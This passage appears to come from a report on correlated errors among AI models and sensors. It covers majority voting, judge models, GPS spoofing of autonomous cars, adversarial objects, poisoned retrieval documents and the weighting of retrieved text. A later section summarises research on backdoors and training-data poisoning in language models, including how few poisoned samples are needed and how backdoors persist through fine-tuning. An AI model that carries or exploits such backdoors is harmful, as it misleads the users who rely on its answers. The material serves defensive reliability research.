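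Shared errors can also affect people whom several organisations assess separately. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, then simulated firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

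### Votes against the best member

Voting corrects fewer errors when models agree on wrong answers. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that together they carried the weight of about two independent votes. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine models were right 290 times and all nine were wrong 51 times. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong less than once.

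When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weighting the models by their known accuracy, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap.

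*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that lawyers and law students wrote and checked. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares the vote with the most accurate single model in both studies.

| Task | Models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
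|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The best single model is a hard standard for the vote to meet, because the researchers could identify that model only with the answer key. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged about 75%, and the vote did better than 11 of them, so someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task can still gain from voting. But 15 independent voters who are each right 75% of the time would have a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain.

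Small panels show the same pattern. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible three-model panel on three benchmarks, drawn from 20 to 30 models per benchmark. The panel's vote beat its best member in 9.95% of panels on general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. Yet in every panel, at least one of the other two members correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong.

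A simple count explains why this is so hard. A vote of three is wrong when at least two members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs' joint error rates counts the questions on which all three fail three times instead of once, so two of those counts have to come off:

chance that the vote is wrong = sum of the three pairs' joint error rates − 2 × chance that all three are wrong

Suppose the best member is wrong 5% of the time and the other two 15%. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 3.5% of the time, less often than the best member. If every pair has an error correlation of 0.3, the vote is wrong at least 6.1% of the time, however often all three fail together. This is worse than the best member alone, because the two weaker members outvote it too often when it is right.

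### When every model fails

Voting cannot produce a right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a limit on any system that returns one of its models' answers. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, the system can be right on at most 95%. The limit applies both to voting and to routers, which send each question to the model predicted to do best.

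Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best single model solved 83.6%, so choosing the right model for each problem could add at most about 11 points. Most of a gain like this seems out of reach in practice. On an easier mix of questions, a router that Chen trained captured only about 9% of the possible gain, and that may have been luck.

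The error correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on about 2.3% of the problems. The observed rate was more than twice as high, though it is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails together, as a small example with three models, A, B and C, shows.

| Question | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
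|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the two panels have the same error rates and correlations. In panel 1, at least one model is right on every question, but the majority is wrong on three. In panel 2, all three models are wrong on the first question, and the majority is right on the rest.

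Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model will probably choose the right answer even by guessing. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of 79 questions. However, five language models graded the written answers, so some of the ten may be shared grading mistakes.

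### Does a different developer help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes. They asked 15 models from five families (a family is a developer's line of related models) to judge whether claims were true, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

Some of the measurements used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is treating a claim as true. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type, the correlation was 0.42 for same-family pairs and 0.35 for different-family pairs, and false agreement was slightly higher for different-family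 pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The benefit is so small because, by the joint-failure formula from the previous section, correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement. The rest comes from the models' individual error rates. A somewhat lower correlation therefore reduces false agreement by about one percentage point, while the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

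The comparison also had a flaw, which Gorbett and colleagues corrected. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Because they could appear only in mixed pairs, they made mixing families look worse than it was. Without them, false agreement was the same for same-family and mixed pairs with one type of probe, and about a point lower for mixed pairs with the other. Among models of similar size, there was no reliable difference between the two kinds of pair.

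Other measurements also suggest that the developer is a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the highest error correlations all came from different developers, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. In the Colombian test, the models grouped more by accuracy than by developer.

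Gorbett and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. False agreement was 13.3% with the answers and 9.1% with the probes. This gain also came almost entirely from fewer errors overall, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

### The contradiction test

All these measurements require an answer key, which a working system doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore developed a test that works without one. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, for example one claim that sixty-one is less than seventy-two and another that it is more. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if no one knows which claim is false.

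The test gives a minimum for false agreement, because it misses pairs on which the models are wrong without contradicting themselves. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, and the test catches these. In the other four, both accept the false claim that sixty-one is larger and reject the true claim that it is smaller, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip.

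When two models both get a whole pair of claims backwards, their answers are consistent with each other. This shared flip is the counterpart of a consistent fault in satellite navigation. If the other claim in the pair were the true one, the same answers would be correct, so no test based only on the answers can distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct answer.

How much the test catches depends on how the models fail. When the researchers used the models' own answers, it caught 71% to 98% of the false agreements, depending on the dataset. These rates were high partly because many of the models tended to answer yes to everything, which produces contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the test caught 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it caught 5% to 77%. Training a model to be consistent removes the contradictions the test relies on, so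 the test catches the least for the models that look most reliable.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false after the same correction. The minimum guaranteed by the test was only 2% to 11%. The test also requires pairs of claims that cannot both be true, because otherwise accepting both would not show that either was false.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false agreements from the models' internal activity. On datasets similar to its training data, it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar datasets, it scored only 0.64 to 0.66.

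### Models that grade other models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges of other models' answers. Shared errors distort the grades because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test that had an answer key. All nine judges gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers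 adjusted for the models' accuracy.

Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab prove that an error made by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. Suppose three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 7 out of ten. Its true quality could be 8, with one judge a point too low, or 5, with all three judges two or three points too high. The scores and their spread are the same in both cases. As with a consistent fault in a receiver, the remedy is an outside reference, here a reliable check of some of the answers.

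The error matters more when a system searches for high scores. Suppose a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any constant offset, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most:

√(2 × v × ln K)

Here v is the variance of the judges' average error, under a standard assumption about how rare large errors are. Raising K from 10 to 1,000 makes this limit 1.7 times as large. Adding judges lowers the limit less if their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.4, nine judges lower it by about a third compared with one judge, and no number of judges can lower it by more than 37%.

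Agreement between AI graders can be misleading. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three people graded legal reasoning about European human rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but even the model closest to the human ranking correlated with it only weakly (0.33).

### Panels that do help

Choosing a panel's members carefully can improve it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou used file compression to measure how differently 38 models write. Compression shortens a text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two replies that share patterns compress better together than separately. To remove the effects of length and of the letters used, they compared each result with the result for scrambled copies of the same replies.

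The researchers compared the models' replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts unrelated to the tests. Pairs of models that wrote more differently chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The effect was modest, and it weakened when they measured meaning with better software.

Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible five-model panels and picked the 200 most varied. They compared these with panels of equally accurate models. An answer counted only if at least three of the five models agreed on it. The varied panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions versus 12.7 for the other panels, and 72.4 correct answers versus 71.6. When four of the five had to agree, the varied panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

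Chen found a similar gain. Three models of roughly equal accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.42, did better than three answers from the best model, whose repeated answers had a correlation of 0.80. The advantage averaged 2.7 points, but on the mathematics problems it was only 2 points and could have been due to chance.

Checking one model against another can still help when their errors are fairly highly correlated. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), by Herambourg and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind the Omni Calculator website, tested five models on 500 everyday calculations. The models were right 45% to 63% of the time, and the correlations between their errors were about 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers interpret this as "partial complementarity rather than redundancy". If two models are each wrong 40% of the time, correlations in that range mean the second is right on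 21% to 36% of the questions the first gets wrong.

One question shows why calculations suit a panel. The models had to calculate the balance on a $50,000 deposit after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gave the correct $53,892.27, while the other three each gave a different wrong amount. The most common answer was therefore correct, although most of the panel was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the three wrong models would have given the same answer and outvoted the other two.

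### Why the mistakes coincide

Shared base models are the best-documented cause of shared mistakes. Developers often build several products on the same base model, and Kim and colleagues found higher agreement between models with the same base architecture. Two Llama models, one of them built on an earlier text-only version, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But shared base models can't explain most of the correlation in Kohli's panel, where models from different developers were almost as correlated as models from the same one.

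**Training on other models' outputs** could make models from different developers alike. Tieman and Markou suggest this as one possible reason their 38 models were so similar, but they didn't test it. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no public statement that the two models are related, and the figure alone can't show what caused the similarity.

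**Common training text** would also affect models from every developer. Kohli's results are consistent with this: when all nine models were wrong, about half of the mistakes were reports of a contradiction where people found none, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. That tendency could come from similar text or from similar training methods. None of these studies could compare the models' training text, so common text remains a plausible guess.

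Hard questions would produce shared errors even in unrelated models, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. Some of the hardest Colombian questions were almost impossible to answer, because two asked about a resolution that the models had not received and another depended on a ruling issued after their training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a different kind of model, for grading answers. On a set of medical questions, the decision model made 92 errors, and three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against an expected 27.5%. Difficult cases are one likely reason.

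Kohli tried to measure the effect of difficulty by grouping the sentence pairs by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. The grouping explained only 6.8% of the gap between the vote and the independent prediction, or 13.5% with finer groups. But questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than this.

Errors in a test's answer key can look like shared model errors, because two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong, and two models are each independently wrong on 5% of the other questions. Their measured error correlation would be 0.36, even though their real mistakes are independent. If each model were independently wrong on 25% of the other questions, the same 3% would produce a correlation of only 0.08.

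Bad answer keys could explain part of why more accurate models look more alike, but they can't explain much of Kohli's result, because the models in that study were wrong about a third of the time. Kohli also found only 2.7 effective votes on the questions that at least 80% of people answered the same way, where the key is most likely to be right. Gorbett and colleagues found error correlations of about 0.3 even on a set of simple, carefully checked statements.

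Grading software can cause similar trouble. The first version of Chen's grader misread long answers and scored one model 26 percentage points too low, so Chen had to regrade every answer.

Afrin and Shihab propose a way to separate errors the models share from errors in the answer key. They prove that random mistakes in one answer key appear as an error common to all the models tested. With two keys whose mistakes are unrelated, a researcher can measure the models' errors against each key and keep only the part that appears in both. The keys should come from different kinds of source, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate judge, because two similar language models could make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

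## Can comparing several inputs protect a learned system from a bad one?

Models whose ordinary mistakes are unrelated can still give the same wrong answer if they all read the same false input, as with the forged invoice. A designer can guard against this by giving the system several inputs to compare, as a receiver compares satellite signals. How well this works depends on how much of the system is corrupted. The corruption may affect only one of a car's sensors or one of several documents that a language model reads, or it may affect the training data or base model behind every component.

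### How a car combines its sensors

Self-driving cars usually work out their position from three sources. Satellite navigation gives a position directly, and inertial sensors track the car's movement between fixes. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and software matches its scans to a stored map.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, surveyed 18 recent papers on combining these sources and found that 14 used a Kalman filter. This method predicts the car's position from inertial data, then corrects the prediction with each new satellite or lidar reading. The size of the correction depends on the reading's weight:

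weight of a reading = variance of the current estimate / (variance of the current estimate + stated variance of the reading)

The filter gives a large weight to a reading with a small stated error, and to any reading that arrives when its own estimate is uncertain. Before using a reading, the filter usually runs a chi-square test like the one in RAIM. It squares the difference between the reading and its estimate, divides by the sum of their variances, and rejects the reading if the result exceeds a limit, often 3.841.

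Suppose the filter's estimate of the car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a false GPS reading with a stated standard deviation of 20 centimetres puts the car 50 centimetres too far left. The test value is 2,500 / 500 = 5, so the filter rejects the reading.

Now suppose the filter's own standard deviation has grown to 40 centimetres. The test value for the same GPS reading is only 1.25, so the filter accepts it with a weight of 80%. This moves the filter's estimate 40 centimetres to the left and reduces its standard deviation to about 18 centimetres. If an accurate lidar reading with a standard deviation of five centimetres arrives next, its test value is 4.6, and the filter rejects it. If the lidar reading had come first, the filter would have accepted it and rejected the GPS reading.

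### When one position source is false

Shen and colleagues found this effect in the positioning software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They fed false GPS positions into recorded sensor data. In 71% of cases, even the most harmful false positions moved the software's estimate by less than 50 centimetres. A car must be more than 90 centimetres off to leave the road, so combining sensors usually worked. In a few cases the error grew exponentially until the software rejected the lidar, which the researchers call a take-over effect. This happened only when the software was relatively unsure of its position, for example because of sensor noise.

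An attacker who can wait for such a moment succeeds far more often. With the best settings for each of six recordings, false GPS positions could push the estimate off the road within two minutes in at least 97% of attempts on each recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. With settings chosen in advance, the success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%.

The weakness affects more than one program and persisted after 2020. *The Ghost Navigator*, an August 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, reports that the car's own motion changes how much the filter relies on GPS. In a draft of the paper, false positions succeeded in at least 86.7% of trials in every scenario, both on Apollo and on a second system. The researchers also made a real vehicle hit the kerb at low speed. For legal reasons they emulated the false signals instead of broadcasting them, so the trial shows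 how the vehicle responds but not how easily someone could deceive its receiver.

Weighting can also fail when nobody interferes. In *FusionCore*, Kharwar (2026) tested a new filter and two versions of a widely used one on 12 recordings from a wheeled robot at the University of Michigan, each 55 to 92 minutes long. The GPS data had a stated standard deviation of three metres, but on most days more than half the errors were larger than that. On the worst day, one fix in 20 was off by more than 53 metres. One version of the widely used filter broke down within 30 seconds on every recording. The other used the stated figure, so it rejected many usable fixes and relied on the wheel sensors, which drifted by up to 50 metres per kilometre. The new filter, which estimates the GPS error from the data, was more accurate on ten of the 12 recordings.

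One of its two defeats shows the opposite danger. After 211 seconds without GPS, the robot received 105 fixes within 24 seconds, all 720 to 840 metres from its true position. By then the filter's position estimate was so uncertain that it accepted them, and its error reached about 788 metres. The older filter rejected them, but only because its limits were too strict in general.

Kharwar proposes rejecting any fix that implies a speed above a limit such as 20 metres per second. This works if the software measures the jump from its own latest estimate. If it measures from the last good fix instead, the false fixes would pass, because 720 metres in 211 seconds is only 3.4 metres per second.

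### Missing data and corrupted data

A system can be built to cope with a missing sensor, because it can detect that the data are absent. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that uses cameras and lidar to find objects around a car. During training, the researchers sometimes removed a whole sensor. The trained detector kept 85.2% of its usual accuracy without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

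Corrupted data are harder to handle than missing data because a corrupted source "remains present and must first be recognized as unreliable", according to *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which tests models that combine several kinds of medical data. On one dataset, corrupting a source lowered the model's score by only 0.014 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but corrupting measurements taken over time did much more harm than corrupting chest X-rays.

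In driving, the losses can be larger. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that corrupted sensors can lower leading systems' scores on a test of scene understanding by 5 to 16 percentage points, and that combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can be worse than using the good one alone. The paper's system estimates the camera's reliability from how far its data diverge from the lidar's, and gives the camera less weight when necessary. When a sensor failed, its score fell by 1.2 points, compared with about five for an earlier system. But the estimate depends on disagreement, so it probably wouldn't help if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

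### Objects that mislead two sensors

A single object can fool a camera and lidar at once, though designers long assumed that nothing would, because cameras record colour and texture while lidar records shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) first tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, using a 3D-printed object that detectors combining the two sensors missed. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a 2022 study misled eight detection algorithms by falsifying lidar data alone, and a 2024 study misled cameras, lidar and radar with a single object.

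In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second detector helps. They inserted a computer-generated pedestrian 5 to 15 metres in front of a car in 50 recorded traffic moments and viewed it from four sides. One detector used only a camera, and the other combined cameras and lidar. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian, in percent.

| Pedestrian | Camera detector | Combined detector | Both |
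|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Designed to evade the camera detector | 78 | 23 | 20 |
| Designed to evade the combined detector | 15 | 87 | 14 |
| Designed to evade both | 68 | 96 | 64 |

On ordinary pedestrians, the two detectors' errors look independent, since one misses 5%, the other misses 20%, and both miss 1%, the product of those rates. Comparing the detectors did help against a pedestrian designed to evade only one of them. But when a pedestrian was designed to evade both, they both missed it 64% of the time, which is also close to the product of their separate miss rates. The deliberate design raised both miss rates without raising the correlation between them, so a low correlation on ordinary data is little evidence that the detectors will back each other up against deliberate deception.

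Changing the detectors didn't help much either. The same pedestrians evaded both detectors in 54% of trials with a different camera detector and in 66% with a different combined detector. However, the whole test ran on a computer, including the lidar's view of the pedestrian, and nobody has shown that a physical copy would work as well.

Detection software can also report objects that do not exist. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) edited 400 recorded scenes so that the camera image and the lidar data both showed the same non-existent car or pedestrian. The software accepted 85.5% of them. Khan and Hasan assumed that someone could deceive both sensors precisely and at the same moment. The result shows that the software has little defence when both sensors give the same false reading, but it does not show how likely that is on a road.

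The way software combines sensors affects what it can check. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, distinguishes early fusion, which merges the sensors' data before detection, from late fusion, which compares the results of separate detectors. Late fusion can reveal a disagreement between the detectors, but it still fails if both sensors are deceived. The review found that few studies test combined sensors and that testing in real traffic is limited.

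Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in another article titled *SoK*. They add that a false reading matters only if it survives the fusion of sensor data and then changes what the vehicle does. They judge many published attacks difficult to carry out on moving vehicles, because distance, angle and weather interfere with precise deception.

A system can defend against a falsified input by checking it against a source that the same attack doesn't affect. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a system that compares the position from lidar with inertial data and switches to inertial navigation when they conflict. The system detected falsified lidar data with over 90% accuracy. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a careful forger can keep false satellite positions numerically consistent with the car's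 motion. It proposes comparing manoeuvres instead, for example by checking whether the satellite positions imply a turn that the cameras don't show.

### The one-half limit

With more than two sources, a system can take the median, or middle value, instead of the average. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a wall, and three healthy ones read 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 metres. If the other two read 50, the average is 26 metres, but the median is 10.1. The median stays within the range of the healthy readings as long as fewer than half the sensors are wrong, whatever the wrong ones read. If a third sensor also reads 50, the median is 50.

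If four sources split two against two, the data look the same whichever pair is corrupted, so no formula can always identify the correct pair. As with two conflicting height readings, the system needs outside information, such as the fault probabilities in ARAIM.

A system can sometimes do better if the corrupted sources don't agree with one another. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models on questions that come with three kinds of input, and replaces one, two or all three with material about other, randomly chosen subjects. People judged that a model should decline about 98% of the questions when all three inputs were wrong, but at most 4% when two were, because the remaining input was usually enough to answer the question. The two wrong inputs were chosen separately and usually didn't support the same false answer. Someone who corrupted two inputs deliberately would make them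 agree.

### Answering from each document separately

Many AI systems search a collection of documents or the web before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Normally the language model reads all the retrieved documents together, so one false document can influence how it interprets the rest. The same can happen when an AI agent reads results from several tools, such as a search engine and a database.

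*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes RobustRAG, a 2024 method in which the model answers the question from each document separately, and software then combines the answers, for example by counting the keywords they share. A false document can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

This separation makes a guarantee possible. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents, of which six support the right answer, two support another answer and two say nothing relevant. If a false document supporting the rival answer replaces one of the six, the count becomes five to three, so the right answer still wins. With two such replacements, the count is tied at four to four. The system can therefore guarantee its answer to this question against one bad document but not two, even though two is only a fifth of the total. The number of bad documents it can tolerate depends on the winning answer's lead, and the limit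 is one-half only when all the good sources agree.

Such a guarantee covers only the effect of the corrupted documents. If most of the genuine documents repeat an outdated figure, the system will return that figure as reliably as it would a correct one.

However, a model that reads one document at a time can't answer a question that needs a date from one document and a name from another, and it has to produce ten answers instead of one. Reading documents in small groups reduces the first problem but makes each bad document more harmful, since it can spoil every group that contains it. The table shows what share of the possible groups drawn from eight documents contain no bad document.

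| Bad documents among eight | One at a time | Groups of two | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 35.7% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 35.7% | 17.9% |

A system can read every possible group of documents of a given size and take a majority vote among the groups' answers. In the worst case, one bad document spoils every group that contains it, so the vote is safe only if more than half of the groups contain no bad documents. With eight documents, the vote tolerates three bad ones if the system reads them singly, two if it reads them in groups of two, and one if it reads them in groups of three.

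*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws groups of three from eight texts. In its standard test, one of the eight is false (20%, rounded down). The method combines numerical representations of the groups instead of counting votes, so its guarantee takes a different form, but a similar trade-off probably applies.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a "consistent majority", a large set of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another. It also gives more weight to documents that the search engine ranks higher, on the grounds that lower-ranked ones are noisier and easier to corrupt. In its tests, the method resisted false documents well and lost little performance when all the documents were genuine, even on questions that need long answers.

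When documents are weighted by search rank, the one-half limit applies to their total weight instead of their number, so the method depends on a trustworthy ranking. If five documents have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the three lowest-ranked have only 6 of the 15 points and can't outvote the other two. But the top two have 9, so two bad documents can outvote the rest if someone gets them to the top of the search results.

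### Copies of one source

All these methods count documents, but their protection depends on how many separate origins the documents have. If ten news sites reprint one press release, all ten articles are wrong whenever the release is wrong. In the formula for the effective number of votes, a correlation of 1 gives one vote, however many copies there are.

Copies of a wrong source can also outvote a correct majority of independent sources. Suppose three independent reports give the right figure and five articles repeat a wrong one from a single press release. The wrong figure wins five to three if we count documents, but loses three to one if we count origins. A vote over documents fails whenever one bad origin supplies more than half of them.

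The false fixes in Kharwar's test caused the same problem for a sensor. Averaging 105 readings with independent errors of about three metres would reduce the error to about 0.3 metres. But these readings all had nearly the same error, more than 700 metres, so averaging could not reduce it. Software that treats such readings as independent lowers its estimate of the error with each new reading, even though the actual error stays about the same.

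Copies are hard to recognise. *RAGSentinel* describes a method called TrustRAG, which groups retrieved documents by similarity of meaning, removes suspicious clusters, and then compares the remaining documents with the language model's internal knowledge. Close similarity is therefore a reason for suspicion, although a majority vote would count it as support. But independent reports of the same fact can also resemble one another, and a rewritten copy may differ enough to go undetected. A reliable record of where each document got its information would be better evidence of copying than its wording, but many documents don't have one.

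### Flaws that every component inherits

A bad document affects the answers to some questions, but corrupted training data can affect a model for as long as people use it. The studies here concern backdoors, planted flaws that make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular cue. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because the model otherwise works normally.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large training set does not cancel the effect of a few bad documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). The number of corrupted documents needed to plant a flaw stayed nearly constant, so the necessary share of corrupted text fell to roughly a fortieth between the smallest training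 set and the largest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task.

The one-half limit therefore offers no protection here. What a model learns is not decided by a majority of its training documents, and if the cue appears only in the corrupted ones, no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it.

A flaw in a published base model can survive when a developer fine-tunes it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a flaw in a model and then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The flaw still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model was 91.55% accurate on the new task, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so its accuracy gave almost no sign of the flaw.

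Flaws designed to last are harder to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), such flaws kept 99 to 100% of their effect through further training on different tasks. In one variation, updating the whole model without repeating any of its earlier training examples reduced the flaw's success rate to 67%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on its earlier task to 81%.

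Inspecting the base model may not help either. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a flaw in an image-recognition model that is dormant in the published version and becomes active only after someone fine-tunes it. A developer would therefore have to test the finished product as well as the base. Weaknesses that nobody planted can also carry over. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that inputs that defeat a base model's safeguards work much better on models built from it than inputs developed on unrelated models do.

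Majority voting can't correct a flaw that all the models inherit from a shared base. Suppose each of three models gives the planted wrong answer 67% of the time when the cue is present. Even if their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 75% of the time, more often than any single model. At 40%, the majority would be wrong 35% of the time, only slightly less often than a single model.

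Models built on a different base model could expose such a flaw, because their answers would differ when the cue appears. This works best if most of the panel is unaffected, since a single clean model would be outvoted. Separate base models can also share a flaw if their developers collected the same corrupted pages from the web. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of documents was enough to plant a flaw in models of very different sizes, which makes this more plausible. But they planted flaws in models they had trained themselves, and did not test whether one set of web pages had affected several companies' models.

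## Which parts of the navigation method carry over to AI?

A panel built on one flawed base model has the same weakness as a receiver that depends on one faulty control centre. ARAIM limits the damage with a list of possible faults, a probability for each and a protection level. Much of this procedure works for learned components. Nobody seems to have published a version for a panel of language models, but researchers at Stanford University have applied RAIM to a neural network that helps aircraft land.

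### A neural network in place of the satellites

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a photograph. Each corner has two pixel coordinates, so the network supplies eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The software knows where the corners are on the ground, so it can calculate where they should appear in the image. It then applies RAIM's chi-square test to the residuals, which are the differences between these calculated positions and the network's measurements.

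The network also estimates its own error for each coordinate, which replaces the stated satellite error. In one example, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No position or orientation of the aircraft fits such a reading, so the residuals were large and the test raised an alarm. When the researchers added a similar mistake to the readings for every validation image, the test statistics were clearly separate from the normal ones.

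Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect a fault if the errors in all four corners are perfectly correlated. Such a consistent fault may be more likely here than among satellites, since all the corners come from one network and one photograph.

In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) added protection levels. They simulated a camera one kilometre from the runway and 150 metres up. With four corners, the protection level along the flight path was more than 400 metres. With 20 points on the runway, it fell to about 32 metres.

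These figures depend on a fault probability the researchers had to assume, because nobody has years of monitoring data for such networks as operators do for satellites. They chose 1 in 10,000 for each point and treated the faults as independent. But one of their examples of a fault is a misidentified runway edge, which would probably move two corners at once. With only four corners, the method can't guard against two faults at a time.

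### A written list of faults

Any designer can list the faults a system must tolerate, how likely each one is and which components it affects. For three models that read invoices, the list might include a misreading by one model, a flaw in a base model that two of them share, a forged invoice and a bug in the software that counts the votes.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, made such a calculation for a system that reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and returns the hazard statements for a substance. Three models read the same page, and the system keeps every statement that at least two of them report. The calculation covers failures of individual models, failures with a shared cause (represented by a beta factor), and failures of the voting software.

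The researchers ran each model ten times on nine substances. For the seven substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. It protected the system against the weaker models' failures but did no better than the best model. They calculated that if the voting software itself failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

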